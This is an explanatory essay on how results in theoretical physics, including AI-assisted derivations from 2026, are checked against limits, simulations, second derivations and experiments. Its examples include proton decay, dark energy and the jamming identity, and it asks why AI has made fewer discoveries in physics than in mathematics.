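Physicists had ways to catch errors long before AI, and a pendulum is enough to show what some of them can do. A pendulum takes slightly longer to swing back and forth when the swings are large. If it swings out to an angle of θ radians, we can multiply the usual period, 2π√(L/g), by a correction that begins 1 + θ²/16. Suppose that an AI system has produced three versions of this correction, and that we compare them with a simulation:

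| Correction | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + θ²/16 | 1.01563 | 1.06250 |
| 1 + θ²/8 | 1.03125 | 1.12500 |
| 1 + 0.06633θ² | 1.01658 | 1.06633 |
| Simulation | 1.01585 | 1.06633 |

The quickest check is to compare the formulas with a known limit. For very small swings the correction should be 1, and all three formulas give 1 when θ is zero, so this check rules out none of them.

The simulation computes the pendulum's motion in tiny steps from the law of motion, without using any of the formulas. Its results clearly rule out the second formula. At θ = 1 the third formula seems to fit best, but only because somebody chose 0.06633 to match the simulation there. The first formula, the correct one, is slightly off because it leaves out smaller terms, which matter less as the swing shrinks. At θ = 0.5 the third formula's error is about three times as large as the first's.

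Claude's early plots were misleading in much the same way. As with formulas fitted to planetary data, the remedy is a further test on cases not used in the fit.

A simulation is a fairly independent check on algebra, since a slip in the algebra is unlikely to appear in the simulation too. However, both start from the same physical law, so their agreement doesn't show that nature follows it. This also applies to EVENT2, the program Claude used, which simulates collisions according to quantum chromodynamics.

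Checking a result against known limits takes even less effort, but someone has to choose the limits. Claude did not know which of the field's standard checks to apply. When Schwartz named one, Claude usually finished it in about five minutes, while he thought a student might have taken two weeks. Each of these checks exposed errors. At another point, Claude had oversimplified a formula to the product of two quantities. The formula passed a check that it reduced to the first quantity when the second was 1, but any product of the two would have passed.

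A second derivation by a different method is a much stronger check, as with the two routes to the nine-loop amplitude, but it can take as much work as the first. Asking another model to repeat or criticise the work takes very little effort, but models often make the same mistakes, as Iyengar found with AI judges. When Chandra and colleagues tested five agents on the Page-time problem without web search, three of them (Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3) calculated lengths where the problem called for areas, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong method.

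Schwartz had a similar experience when he asked GPT and Gemini to check Claude's calculations. They caught real mistakes, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had failed to solve. He took agreement among all three as a good sign, but found a few places where all of them had missed some terms. None seemed able to correctly apply a standard procedure for removing infinities, and they could not work out what to do with a leftover log(4π).

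### Computing or expert reading?

Expert review was scarcer than computing in all of these projects. GPT-6-Astra worked through the 50 TheoPhysEval problems for $116, while Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. Ansari and colleagues left 14 of CritPt's 70 challenges unreviewed because they had too few people with the right expertise. For a similar reason, 54 of their 250 rejected answers had only one reviewer each. Some calculations need a lot of computing, and Chandra and colleagues expect harder problems to cost more.

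Experts can save time by checking mainly the answers on which two good models disagree. With web search, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 TheoPhysEval problems, and GPT-6-Astra solved the same 46 and three more. Their answers would have differed on those three, and perhaps also on the one that both failed, so an expert would have had three or four problems to examine instead of 50. This works only if the models seldom make the same mistake, which was not true of the models Schwartz used.

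Long calculations also need each step to be far more reliable than short ones do. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and errors are independent and go uncaught, it would complete all 102 steps in Schwartz's plan correctly only about one time in eight. At 99.9% per step, it would do so about nine times in ten. Better models could therefore save experts a lot of reading, but cheaper computing would help only if it were used to run checks that reliably catch the remaining errors.

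## Which claims about nature can only measurement settle?

Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, told the New York Times that a theory can be completely consistent and still not be the one that describes nature, according to Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026). One such theory looked so promising in the 1970s that groups in the United States, France and Japan put detectors underground to test it.

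### A unified theory and the lifetime of the proton

Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the theory, called SU(5), in 1974. It treats the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces as parts of a single force. It sorts the 15 matter particles of one generation into a group of five and a group of ten, whose anomalies cancel (Nagata, Hebecker and Hisano, *Grand Unified Theories*, 2025). The group of five contains the electron, the neutrino and the anti-down quark in its three colours.

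The electric charges in each group must add up to zero. If the anti-down quark has charge q, then 3q − 1 + 0 = 0, so q is 1/3 and the down quark has charge −1/3. The up quark's charge is one unit higher, or 2/3. A proton consists of two up quarks and a down quark, so its charge is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. This is exactly opposite to the electron's charge, so SU(5) explains why atoms are neutral.

The theory also has 24 force carriers, and physicists have found only 12. The other 12, called X bosons, can turn quarks into particles like the electron. A proton could then fall apart, most often into a positron and a neutral pion. Its average lifetime would be proportional to

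M⁴ / (α²m⁵)

where M is the mass of the X boson, α is the strength of the unified force and m is the mass of the proton. Making the X boson ten times as heavy makes the proton last 10,000 times as long. Early versions of SU(5) predicted 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ years, according to *Deep Underground Science and Engineering Laboratory* (2011). *With Neutrino Masses Revealed, Proton Decay is the Missing Link* gives a more cautious upper end of about 10³² years.

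Physicists can look for proton decay by monitoring many protons at once, even if the average proton lifetime is far longer than the age of the universe, about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years. Decays happen at random, so if the average lifetime is 10³⁰ years, about one proton in 10³⁰ will decay each year. Super-Kamiokande, a detector under a mountain in Japan, is a tank of 50,000 tonnes of very pure water with more than 11,000 light sensors facing inwards. A decaying proton would produce faint rings of light.

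Takenaka, Abe and colleagues (2020), in *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰*, went through the data from 1996 to 2018, which were equivalent to watching 450,000 tonnes of water for a year. That much water contains about 1.5 × 10³⁵ protons. The search would have caught about 38% of decays into a positron and a neutral pion, so we can work out how many it should have found:

| Average lifetime | Decays in the water | Decays the search would catch |
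|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ years | 150,000 | 57,000 |
| 10³² years | 1,500 | 570 |
| 2.4 × 10³⁴ years | 6 | 2.4 |

The search found no such decays. When the expected number is 2.4, a search will still find none about one time in ten by chance. Takenaka and colleagues therefore concluded, with 90% confidence, that the lifetime for this kind of decay is more than 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. Super-Kamiokande has since looked for rarer kinds of decay, such as those that produce two neutral pions or an invisible particle, and in 2026 reported no sign of either.

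These measurements exclude only the simplest version of SU(5). That version also gives the wrong masses for some particles, and the strengths of its three forces do not meet at a single energy. Senjanović and Zantedeschi (2024), in *Minimal SU(5) theory on the edge*, show that adding extra terms to the equations can fix these problems. The modified theory remains viable in a narrow range of its adjustable parameters, where the proton's lifetime is unusually long. Both physicists had previously said the theory was ruled out. But *Proton decay and grand unification* (2009) had already argued that once physicists add such terms to correct the masses, the theory is no longer predictive.

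### More consistent universes than anyone could check

String theory presents a harder problem than SU(5), which was a single theory with a definite prediction. It describes every particle as a tiny vibrating string, and one of the vibrations behaves like a graviton, so the theory includes gravity. It usually needs ten dimensions, and physicists assume six of them are curled up too small to notice. How they are curled up determines which particles and forces appear in the other four.

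Physicists call the set of possible solutions of string theory the string landscape. *The String Landscape, the Swampland, and the Missing Corner* (2017) cites an estimate of at least 10 to the power 272,000 for one class of solutions, though some may be the same solution written in different ways. If a consistency check rejected all but one in 10 to the power 100 of them, at least 10 to the power 271,900 would remain.

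In *The String Landscape and the Swampland* (2005), the string theorist Cumrun Vafa suggested that many theories outside the landscape could be excluded on principle. They look consistent but become inconsistent when gravity is included. Vafa named these theories the swampland, and physicists have since proposed many rules for recognising them. *Lectures on the string landscape and the Swampland* (Agmon, Bedroya and colleagues, 2022) explains how the known solutions of string theory motivate the swampland programme.

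Under a proposed rule called the weak gravity conjecture, a theory with a force like electromagnetism must contain a particle for which that force is at least as strong as gravity. Our world passes easily, since two electrons repel each other about 4 × 10⁴² times as strongly as gravity pulls them together. A vast number of imaginary worlds also pass, so this is another check that is necessary but not sufficient. It is less secure than anomaly cancellation because nobody has proved it.

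In 2018, Vafa and others proposed a bolder rule, which forbids empty space from having a constant positive energy. Most cosmologists think our universe has such an energy. *The string theory swampland* (2021) says that if the real world lies in the swampland, either string theory or the swampland programme would probably be wrong. Physicists reached the rule by internal arguments, but they need telescope observations to find out whether it holds in our universe.

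### Testing a theory on data that already exist

A test against nature can take very little work if someone has already made the measurements. The best-known example is Mercury's orbit, which turns 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory predicts. In general relativity, the extra turn in each orbit is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is the orbit's average radius, and e measures how far the orbit is from a circle. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury goes round 415 times a century, which gives 43.0.

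In November 1915, Einstein calculated that general relativity accounted for a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Urbain Le Verrier had discovered the discrepancy in 1859, using records of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun that went back to 1697. Einstein could test his theory with little work because astronomers had already spent two centuries making the observations.

Another theory had already matched the same number. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might fall off as 1/r^2.00000016 instead of 1/r². This also gives Mercury an extra 43 arcseconds a century, but Hall chose the exponent to produce that figure, so the agreement was no evidence for his law.

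Hall's law could still be tested on the Moon. It predicts that every orbit turns by an extra 0.1035 arcseconds per revolution. The Moon goes round the Earth 1,337 times a century, so its orbit should turn by an extra 138 arcseconds in that time. By 1903 Ernest Brown had calculated the Moon's motion accurately enough to rule this out.

Old data can test a theory if nobody used them to choose it. Data used to set an adjustable number only tune the theory, and a theory with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any data. Murayama and Pierce concluded in *Not Even Decoupling Can Save Minimal Supersymmetric SU(5)* that proton-decay searches had easily excluded the simplest supersymmetric version of SU(5). *Proton Decay in Minimal Supersymmetric SU(5)* replied that the theory could still fit if physicists allowed more freedom in the masses and mixing of the undiscovered particles. That may be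 true, but a fit obtained this way gives us little reason to believe the theory.

Agreement with a measurement is harder to interpret when the theorist knew the answer in advance. Einstein knew about Mercury's 43 arcseconds, and an earlier version of his theory had given only 18, so he could have kept changing the equations until they matched. The result is convincing because he had other reasons for the final equations, such as requiring them to take the same form in all coordinate systems, and they contained no number he could adjust to fit Mercury.

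Using AI makes this harder to judge. A language model's training data probably covers every famous anomaly in physics, and the model can discard thousands of failed theories without anyone seeing them. One remedy is to fix the theory's predictions before comparing them with unreleased data. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, for example, has recorded 47 million galaxies and quasars, but its 2025 results used only 14 million galaxies, according to *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026). The rest could provide a fairly cheap test of a theory proposed now.

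### Is dark energy changing?

DESI's results also show that existing data may not give a clear answer. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and physicists call whatever causes this dark energy. They describe it by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If dark energy is a constant energy of empty space, w is always −1. To look for change, cosmologists often use the formula

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

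where a is the size of the universe compared with today. If w₀ were −0.8 and wₐ were −0.7, for example, w would be −0.8 now but −1.15 when the universe was half its present size.

DESI measures a pattern in the spacing of galaxies, which acts as a ruler for the expansion. Cosmologists combine it with radiation left over from the early universe, called the cosmic microwave background (CMB), and with exploding stars called Type Ia supernovae, whose brightness shows how far away they are. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) compares how strongly different combinations have favoured changing dark energy. The unit is the standard deviation, σ:

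| Data combined with DESI | First DESI release | Second release | After supernova recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMB | 2.6σ | 3.1σ | 3.1σ |
| CMB and Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.5σ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| CMB and Union supernovae | 3.5σ | 3.8σ | 3.3σ |
| CMB and Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 3.9σ | 4.2σ | 3.3σ |

If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 4.2σ result about once in 37,000 tries, and a 3.3σ result about once in 1,000. Particle physicists usually wait for 5σ before claiming a discovery.

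The largest drop in significance came after the Dark Energy Survey reanalysed its existing supernovae with a better calibration of their brightness. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) gives the survey's own figure after the reanalysis as 3.2σ. The different supernova collections now agree better than before, which makes the weaker result more believable than the old 4.2σ.

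The strength of the evidence that dark energy changes also depends on how analysts test for it. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, tried five formulas for w and three sets of supernovae, and got results from 2.1σ to 3.7σ. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) points out that cosmologists repeat the test whenever new data arrive, which makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, they would need 1.96σ for one look at the data but 2.58σ for five. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) describes a range of analyses, including one that found no evidence of change.

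The evidence that dark energy is changing is interesting but inconclusive. If it is changing, the 2018 swampland rule will have avoided a serious problem. This would do little to confirm string theory, since many theories without strings also allow dark energy to change.

### Waiting for a measurement

Testing a prediction can take longer than a career when nobody has yet taken the right data. Peter Higgs and others proposed the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists found the particle in 2012. The theory did not predict its mass, so they had to search a wide range of masses with a series of colliders. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and the LIGO detectors, which cost roughly a billion dollars, first recorded one in 2015. The wave changed the length of the detectors' four-kilometre arms by less than the width of a proton.

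The next big collider would take longer still. In 2025 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a feasibility study for a ring 91 kilometres around. The estimated cost of the tunnel and a first machine is about 15 billion Swiss francs, and collisions would start in the second half of the 2040s. A more powerful machine would follow in the same tunnel in the 2070s. Even that machine could not produce the X bosons of SU(5), which would have to be around a billion times heavier than anything it could make.

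Smaller projects are also slow. Fermilab's *Construction begins on massive underground neutrino experiment* (2026) reports that in November 2026 crews were still assembling the outer steel frame of a neutrino detector nearly a mile underground in South Dakota. Neutrinos are particles that hardly interact with matter, so the detector has to be huge.

Some measurements are quick. Most physicists assumed that the weak force treats left and right alike, but in 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had tested this. Within months, Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues showed that it does not, by cooling radioactive cobalt in a magnetic field and measuring which way the electrons came out. The laboratory equipment they needed already existed, but the equipment to test a theory whose effects appear only at enormous energies may not exist for decades.

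### What AI can speed up

AI can help design experiments. *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* (Leong, 2026) describes how the physicist Mario Krenn's group got stuck on a quantum experiment and left a program running overnight, which by morning had found a strange arrangement of equipment that worked. In 2025, Krenn and two colleagues published dozens of computer-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors that did better in simulations than the leading human design. Someone would still have to build one to find out whether it works, because a simulation may leave out whatever makes a real detector fail.

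Better analysis can also get more out of the same data. Takenaka and colleagues improved their software enough to use water near the walls of the tank, where decays are harder to recognise. This raised the usable amount from 22,500 to 27,200 tonnes. But the extra water made the search only about 12% more sensitive, and no software could have replaced the two decades of observation.

An AI system that analyses data needs checking too. The proton-decay search must exclude neutrinos from the atmosphere, which sometimes produce similar flashes. Takenaka and colleagues simulated 2,000 years of these neutrinos and estimated that 0.59 false events would pass their selection. If the true number had been ten times higher, they would probably have seen about six and might have announced that protons decay.

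A neural network trained on such simulations could make this worse by learning features that the simulation gets wrong. Testing it on more simulated events would not reveal the problem, so physicists look for real events to compare with. In this case, an earlier experiment had fired a beam of neutrinos at a smaller tank of water. Physicists used those events to estimate 1.63 false events per million tonnes of water per year, before one of the final selection steps. The simulation gave 1.83, which agrees within the uncertainties.

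In 2010, a few LIGO physicists tested their collaboration by secretly adding a fake signal to the data. The rest of the collaboration found it, analysed it for months and wrote a paper before learning that it was fake. The same test would work for an AI system, provided it could not find out which signals were fake. But people would have to know what kind of signal to insert, so they would learn less about how the system would handle something unexpected.

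### Dawid's case for confirmation without experiments

Some people think that theorists can learn more about nature from the desk than this suggests. The most careful defence comes from Richard Dawid, a philosopher who trained as a physicist, in his 2013 book *String Theory and the Scientific Method*. He starts from the number of theories that could meet all the usual scientific requirements and fit the existing data. If there are very few, then a theory that does so has a good chance of being right. Nobody can count theories that nobody has thought of, so Dawid uses three kinds of indirect evidence:

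1. Physicists have searched hard for other theories that do the same job and have not found any.
2. Earlier theories in the same field that also seemed to have no rivals usually turned out to be right when experimenters tested them. The Standard Model is his main example.
3. The theory explains things that nobody designed it to explain. String theory began as an attempt to describe the strong force, and physicists later realised that it contained gravity.

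Dawid thinks all three apply to string theory, and that together they justify some confidence in it. The first is the easiest to examine with numbers. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have few possible rivals or many. It has a 50% chance of being right if there are few rivals and a 1% chance if there are many, so its overall chance is 25.5%. Now suppose physicists search thoroughly and find no rival, which is four times as likely if there are few as if there are many. The probability that there are few rises to 80%, and the theory's chance of being right rises to about 40%.

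In a 2014 article in *Nature*, the physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk attacked the argument, saying that we cannot know there are no alternatives because we may simply not have found them. They also questioned whether gravity has to be unified with the other forces at all. They worried that if physicists relaxed the demand for experimental tests, the public would have less reason to trust science, and they suggested asking the supporters of any theory what evidence would persuade them to give it up.

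The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who wrote *Lost in Math* (2018), worries more about how physicists choose what to work on. They tend to choose topics that already have jobs and funding, and they share ideas about which theories are beautiful. If few people look for rivals, we learn very little from not finding one. In the example above, a search that would find nothing whether or not a rival exists leaves the theory's chance at 25.5%.

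Dawid has replied that his critics misread the word "confirmation". In philosophy it means evidence that makes a theory more probable, and he agrees that only experiments can conclusively establish a theory. He also agrees that the first argument is weak alone, since physicists might be bad at finding alternatives. He therefore needs the second argument, which is that if physicists in a field have often been right when they saw no alternative, they are probably not missing many.

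That makes the track record the most important part of the argument, and the record comes from experiments. It also depends on which theories we count. We should count the Standard Model, but arguably also the simplest SU(5) theory, which some of the same people built with the same methods. String theory is much further from any experiment than the Standard Model was in the 1970s, so the Standard Model's success may not carry over to it.

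AI could change the first argument. If AI systems searched very widely for rivals to string theory and found none, Hossenfelder's objection would be weaker. If they found a hundred, Dawid's argument would fail. Either result would be easier to interpret if the systems had not learned what makes a good theory from the same papers as physicists.

### Counting the failures

Physicists have sometimes made successful predictions by trusting elegant principles. In 1928 Paul Dirac found an equation for the electron that satisfied both quantum mechanics and special relativity. It had extra solutions that seemed to make no sense. At first he hoped they described the proton, but other physicists showed that the particle they described would need the same mass as the electron. In 1931 he predicted a positively charged electron, now called the positron. Carl Anderson found it the next year in a photograph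 of cosmic rays, though he had not set out to test the prediction.

In the other famous case, general relativity, Einstein started from experimental evidence as well as elegance. He relied on the fact that all objects fall at the same rate, which experimenters had checked very precisely. Dirac likewise combined two theories that had already passed many tests. Astronomers measured starlight bending around the Sun within four years of Einstein's final equations, so physicists might have found out quickly if he had been wrong.

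Textbooks give much less space to the elegant ideas that failed. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in a fluid that filled space. Fred Hoyle and others argued in 1948 that the universe had always looked much the same. Einstein spent most of his last thirty years on unified theories that did not succeed. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the particles that supersymmetry predicts, but it has not found any.

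Leaving out such cases can make a method look much better than it is. Suppose 100 elegant theories make predictions and five are right. If people remember all five successes but only ten of the 95 failures, elegance seems to work one time in three, when it works one time in 20. Nobody has a complete list of real successes and failures, so the true rate is unknown.

A few failures later proved useful. In 1918 Hermann Weyl tried to unify gravity and electromagnetism by letting lengths change from place to place. Einstein objected that atoms would then give off different colours of light depending on where they had been, which they do not. Physicists later applied the same mathematics to a different quantity, and it became the gauge symmetry that the Standard Model relies on.

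The search for proton decay also produced results that nobody had planned. *DUSEL Theory White Paper* (2008) reports that in 1987 two of the detectors built for it, Kamiokande in Japan and IMB in Ohio, recorded neutrinos from an exploding star. Super-Kamiokande later helped to show that neutrinos change from one type to another, which means that they have mass. The original Standard Model was internally consistent, but it treated neutrinos as massless.

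## Has cheap checking led to discovery in physics as it has in mathematics?

AI's record of discovery in theoretical physics does not yet resemble its record in mathematics, even though much of theoretical physics needs no new measurement. This suggests that easy checking is not enough to produce discoveries, though part of the gap comes from how people sort problems into the two fields.

### The two records

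In mathematics, AI systems have settled long-famous problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI had announced solutions to ten open problems by early August 2026, each with a Lean certificate. The result on the Navier–Stokes equations followed in September and the one on the Riemann hypothesis in November. Chandra and colleagues also list a proof about percolation, and note that some people who prompted AI agents to solve open problems had no formal expertise in mathematics.

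In physics, they wrote in October, autonomous agents had "not achieved a notable breakthrough". These are the main results of 2026 in which AI played a part:

| Month | Result | AI's part | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Formula for an overlooked set of gluon amplitudes | Guessed and proved the general formula | Physicists checked it by hand against a recursion |
| March | The same for gravitons | Did most of the derivation | Two derivations agreed, and later a third |
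| June | An identity in the theory of jamming | Derived nearly all of the proof | Two physicists read the proof |
| August | Positivity of the Veneziano amplitude | "Assistance" | Exact computer algebra |
| September | Nine-loop amplitude | Did the whole calculation | Two methods agreed, and an expert tested the answer |
| October | Candidate definition of the Standard Model on a grid | Led the proof | Lean, a simpler test case and a second derivation |

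Physicists who knew the subject chose every one of these problems, and several had already done much of the work.

The percolation result shows how much the answer depends on which problems we count as physics. Percolation is a model of fluid seeping through porous rock. We take an infinite grid and open each link between neighbouring points with probability p. Above a critical value of p, the open links form an infinite connected cluster. The new proof shows that there is no infinite cluster at exactly the critical value, in any number of dimensions from two up. Physicists have studied this model for decades, the Navier–Stokes equations describe real fluids, and OpenAI's Yang–Mills result concerns gluons. If we counted all three as physics, AI would already have solved some of the field's best-known problems. People usually count them as mathematics because each has an exact statement that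 a proof can settle. The most checkable problems in physics therefore tend to be counted as mathematics, which makes the record of discovery in physics look worse.

### Why spheres jam

If we pour marbles into a jar and press down, at some density they lock together and the pile becomes rigid. Physicists call this jamming. In a jammed packing, many pairs of spheres are separated by tiny gaps, and the number of gaps of size h grows like 1/h^α as h shrinks. Very weak forces between touching spheres are rare, and the number of forces of size f falls like f^θ as f shrinks. Each exponent seems to have nearly the same value in any number of dimensions.

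In 2014 Giorgio Parisi, Francesco Zamponi and three colleagues worked out the theory for spheres in infinitely many dimensions, where the mathematics is simpler. It depends on three numbers:

a = 0.29213…, b = 0.70787…, c = 0.41574…

They could prove that b = (1 + c)/2. They also saw that a + b = 1 to as many digits as they could calculate, but couldn't prove it.

The missing proof mattered because of a rival argument. Matthieu Wyart and collaborators had started from the idea that a jammed packing is only just mechanically stable, and had concluded that α = 1/(2 + θ). In the 2014 theory, α is a/b, or 0.41269, and θ is 0.42311. Since 1/2.42311 is also 0.41269, the two approaches agree numerically, and they agree exactly if a + b is exactly 1.

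Parisi and Zamponi (2026) obtained the proof in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming* through a 40-prompt conversation with Claude. For most of the conversation, they had the model study the equations numerically and write a program to test the identity to high precision. They asked for a proof only at the end, and they say that Claude Opus 4.7 essentially found it by itself.

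The theory contains a function f(t), which falls from 1 to 0 as t increases, and a function p(t), which is positive because it comes from a probability. We need three integrals over all t:

K = ∫ p f(1 − f) dt, N = ∫ p f²(1 − f) dt, D = ∫ p (f′)² dt

The main step is to multiply the equation for p by f(1 − f) and integrate. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K

The 2014 paper had already shown that D = 2N, so the left side is zero. Then either a + b = 1 or K is zero. But if f stays between 0 and 1, K can't be zero, because f(1 − f) is never negative and is positive while f is decreasing.

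Showing that f stays in this range was the hardest part. The equation for f has other solutions that dip below zero. The proof rules them out by going back to the fuller theory, where a related quantity obeys an equation biologists use to model a spreading population. If that quantity starts between 0 and 1, it stays there.

Parisi and Zamponi checked the argument by reading it, without using Lean. They found inconsistencies in an early version, which the model corrected when they pointed them out. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refined some minor steps. The two physicists then edited the draft, cut some obscure passages that the proof didn't need, and published the whole conversation. Years of numerical work had already made the identity very likely to be true, so they only had to check whether the argument was sound. The new equation can also be tested numerically, since it holds for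 other values of c, where a + b isn't 1 and neither side is zero.

The proof takes the 2014 equations as given. There is strong numerical evidence that they have the solution physicists rely on, but nobody has proved this rigorously, so the theorem is about a physical theory whose foundations are still partly unproved.

Parisi and Zamponi said they missed the proof because they hadn't even tried this approach. They had expected some deep, hidden relation between the two functions. The idea that worked was simple, but it took a lot of algebra to see that it would work. Problems like this suit AI because a model can easily try many calculations that look unpromising.

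### An infinite list of inequalities

In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano wrote down a scattering amplitude that physicists later recognised as describing strings. It implies an endless series of particles with higher and higher masses and spins. For each combination of mass and spin, the amplitude contains a coefficient that is a sum of squares if the theory makes sense, so none of the coefficients may be negative. For the spinless particle at the first massive level, the coefficient is

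(26 − D) / (8(D − 1))

where D is the number of spacetime dimensions. This is zero when D is 26 and −1/208 when D is 27, so the theory fails above 26 dimensions. One of the infinitely many other coefficients might have been negative at 26 or below. In 1972 physicists ruled this out with the no-ghost theorem, which works with the string's possible states. They had no direct proof from Veneziano's formula that covered all 26 dimensions.

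Chen and Yin (2026), in *Exact All-Level Positivity of the Bosonic Veneziano Amplitude*, found a proof. They reduced almost all the inequalities to a single polynomial with 1,360 terms and handled the few remaining cases separately. The polynomial's variables are never negative and its coefficients are all positive whole numbers, so the total must be positive. For the same reason, x² + 3x + 2 is positive whenever x is zero or more. A short computer program rebuilds the polynomial and checks every sign exactly.

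This is about as close to a decisive check as physics gets outside Lean, though people still have to follow the steps that lead to the polynomial. But the answer was already known, and Chen and Yin say the polynomial doesn't yet explain physically why the coefficients are positive. They thank GPT-5.6 Sol for "assistance" without describing what it did, so the paper is weak evidence about AI.

### The Standard Model on a grid

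The October result is the most important on the list if it holds up. The Standard Model has passed experimental tests for decades, but physicists have never had a complete definition of it. Adding up loop orders works only when the forces are weak, so it is little help in calculating the proton's mass, which comes mostly from the motion and interactions of the quarks and gluons inside.

For the strong force, physicists get around this by replacing space and time with a grid of points. The weak force makes this much harder because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. On a grid with spacing s, a particle's momentum k appears in the simplest equation as sin(sk)/s. When k is small, this almost equals k, as it should. But the sine is also zero when k is π/s, so the grid contains an unwanted second particle with the opposite handedness.

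Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger found a way to keep only the left-handed particles. Their method requires physicists to choose an angle, called a phase, for every possible arrangement of the force fields. The choices must fit together smoothly and respect gauge symmetry. Martin Lüscher showed how to make them for simpler theories that resemble electromagnetism, but the problem remained unsolved for the full Standard Model for more than 25 years.

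*A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) offers a solution. According to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), Nathaniel Craig, a physicist and visiting scientist at OpenAI, had a strategy but couldn't prove that it worked in every case he needed. He revised the strategy several times with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts, and Astra then led the proof. The proof compares the original grid with finer and finer ones and adds up the changes in phase. The sum converges because the Standard Model's anomalies cancel.

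Craig describes three checks besides human review. Lean accepted a formal version of the main proof. The researchers also used a similar construction in two dimensions to compare the formulas with direct calculations. A second derivation, with the steps in roughly the opposite order, gave an equivalent answer. Craig considers this last kind of check perhaps the most convincing in theoretical physics, and warns that a Lean check isn't conclusive.

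However, AI agents checked whether the Lean statements matched the mathematics in the paper, and Astra ran the tests that Craig and colleagues had proposed. Mistakes in the definitions could therefore have gone unnoticed, as they did at first with Yang–Mills theory. Two specialists, Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir, did question Craig closely throughout the project.

Craig calls the result a "candidate" definition. Physicists still have to show that the theory behaves properly as the grid spacing shrinks to zero, and the construction isn't yet practical for simulations. It also makes no new prediction about nature. But unlike most of the other results, it concerns the theory that describes our world.

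### How AI does on a whole research project

All of these successes began with a well-defined problem. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents perform when they have to do more of the research themselves. Forty-two physicists built 56 tasks from their own projects in theory, computation and experiment, which had taken about 270 days each on average. An agent received brief instructions like those a professor might give at the start of a project. It then had to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper.

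To pass, an agent had to get the right numerical results, and another AI agent had to judge that its paper and methods met the requirements the task's author considered essential. You et al. tested 22 models, some at more than one setting, and ran each configuration three times on every task, for 168 runs per configuration. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 46 runs, or 27%. GPT-6 Astra passed 23% at its highest setting.

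Claude Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in about 77 runs, but 31 of those failed on the other requirements, so checking only the numbers would have been misleading. For a research project, a correct final number can therefore be a fairly weak check on the quality of the work.

People then read all 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra at a slightly lower setting to see what had gone wrong. They labelled 143 failures, some with several causes:

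| Problem | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Reasoning that wasn't rigorous enough | 48% |
| Poor physical intuition | 34% |
| Missing or misusing the literature | 27% |
| Not following the instructions | 26% |

Ordinary physics mistakes, such as a wrong calculation, were less important. A common failure of rigour was circular checking, in which the agent tested its answer with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. Agents with poor intuition often missed the main source of error in an experiment, or kept adjusting the wrong setting when something didn't work. The graders also wrongly failed nine runs, and passing them would have raised this configuration's score from 15% to 20%.

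AI scores far lower on FrontierPhysics than on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but this may have more to do with the length and openness of the physics tasks than with the subject. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, where the problems have definite answers. The same model did equally well on physics problems with definite answers in the test by Chandra and colleagues. Nobody has yet run an equivalent test in which AI agents take a mathematics project from a professor's rough idea to a finished paper.

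### Why there has been no breakthrough yet

Chandra and colleagues point out that people still have to choose good questions and turn them into calculations. If a calculation is too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is just as interesting. In their experience, agents are bad at changing direction and also lack taste. When asked for new problems, agents tend to get absorbed in details that a physicist would find dull. Chandra and colleagues admit that they can't quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences. The failures of intuition in FrontierPhysics give these impressions some independent support.

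A lack of taste can't be the whole explanation, because AI has the same weakness in mathematics. It proved the Riemann hypothesis but didn't have to come up with it. Mathematicians have left long lists of precise questions that everyone agrees are worth answering. The most famous open questions in physics are much vaguer, such as what dark matter is or how gravity fits with quantum mechanics. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) gives this vagueness as one of the main reasons to expect physics to take a different path. When physicists did have a precise question, such as whether a + b = 1, AI could often help. The shortage of precise questions is probably the best single explanation for the gap between the two fields.

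Weak checks explain less than we might expect. Physicists checked every result in the table, usually within weeks, and there is no known case of an AI system making a great theoretical discovery that nobody could verify. But weak checks may hinder AI systems earlier, during research and training. An agent that can't tell when its own work has gone wrong will abandon good ideas and pursue bad ones. The circular checking in FrontierPhysics is an example of this difficulty in detecting errors. Developers also can't easily train agents on problems that lack reliable scores.

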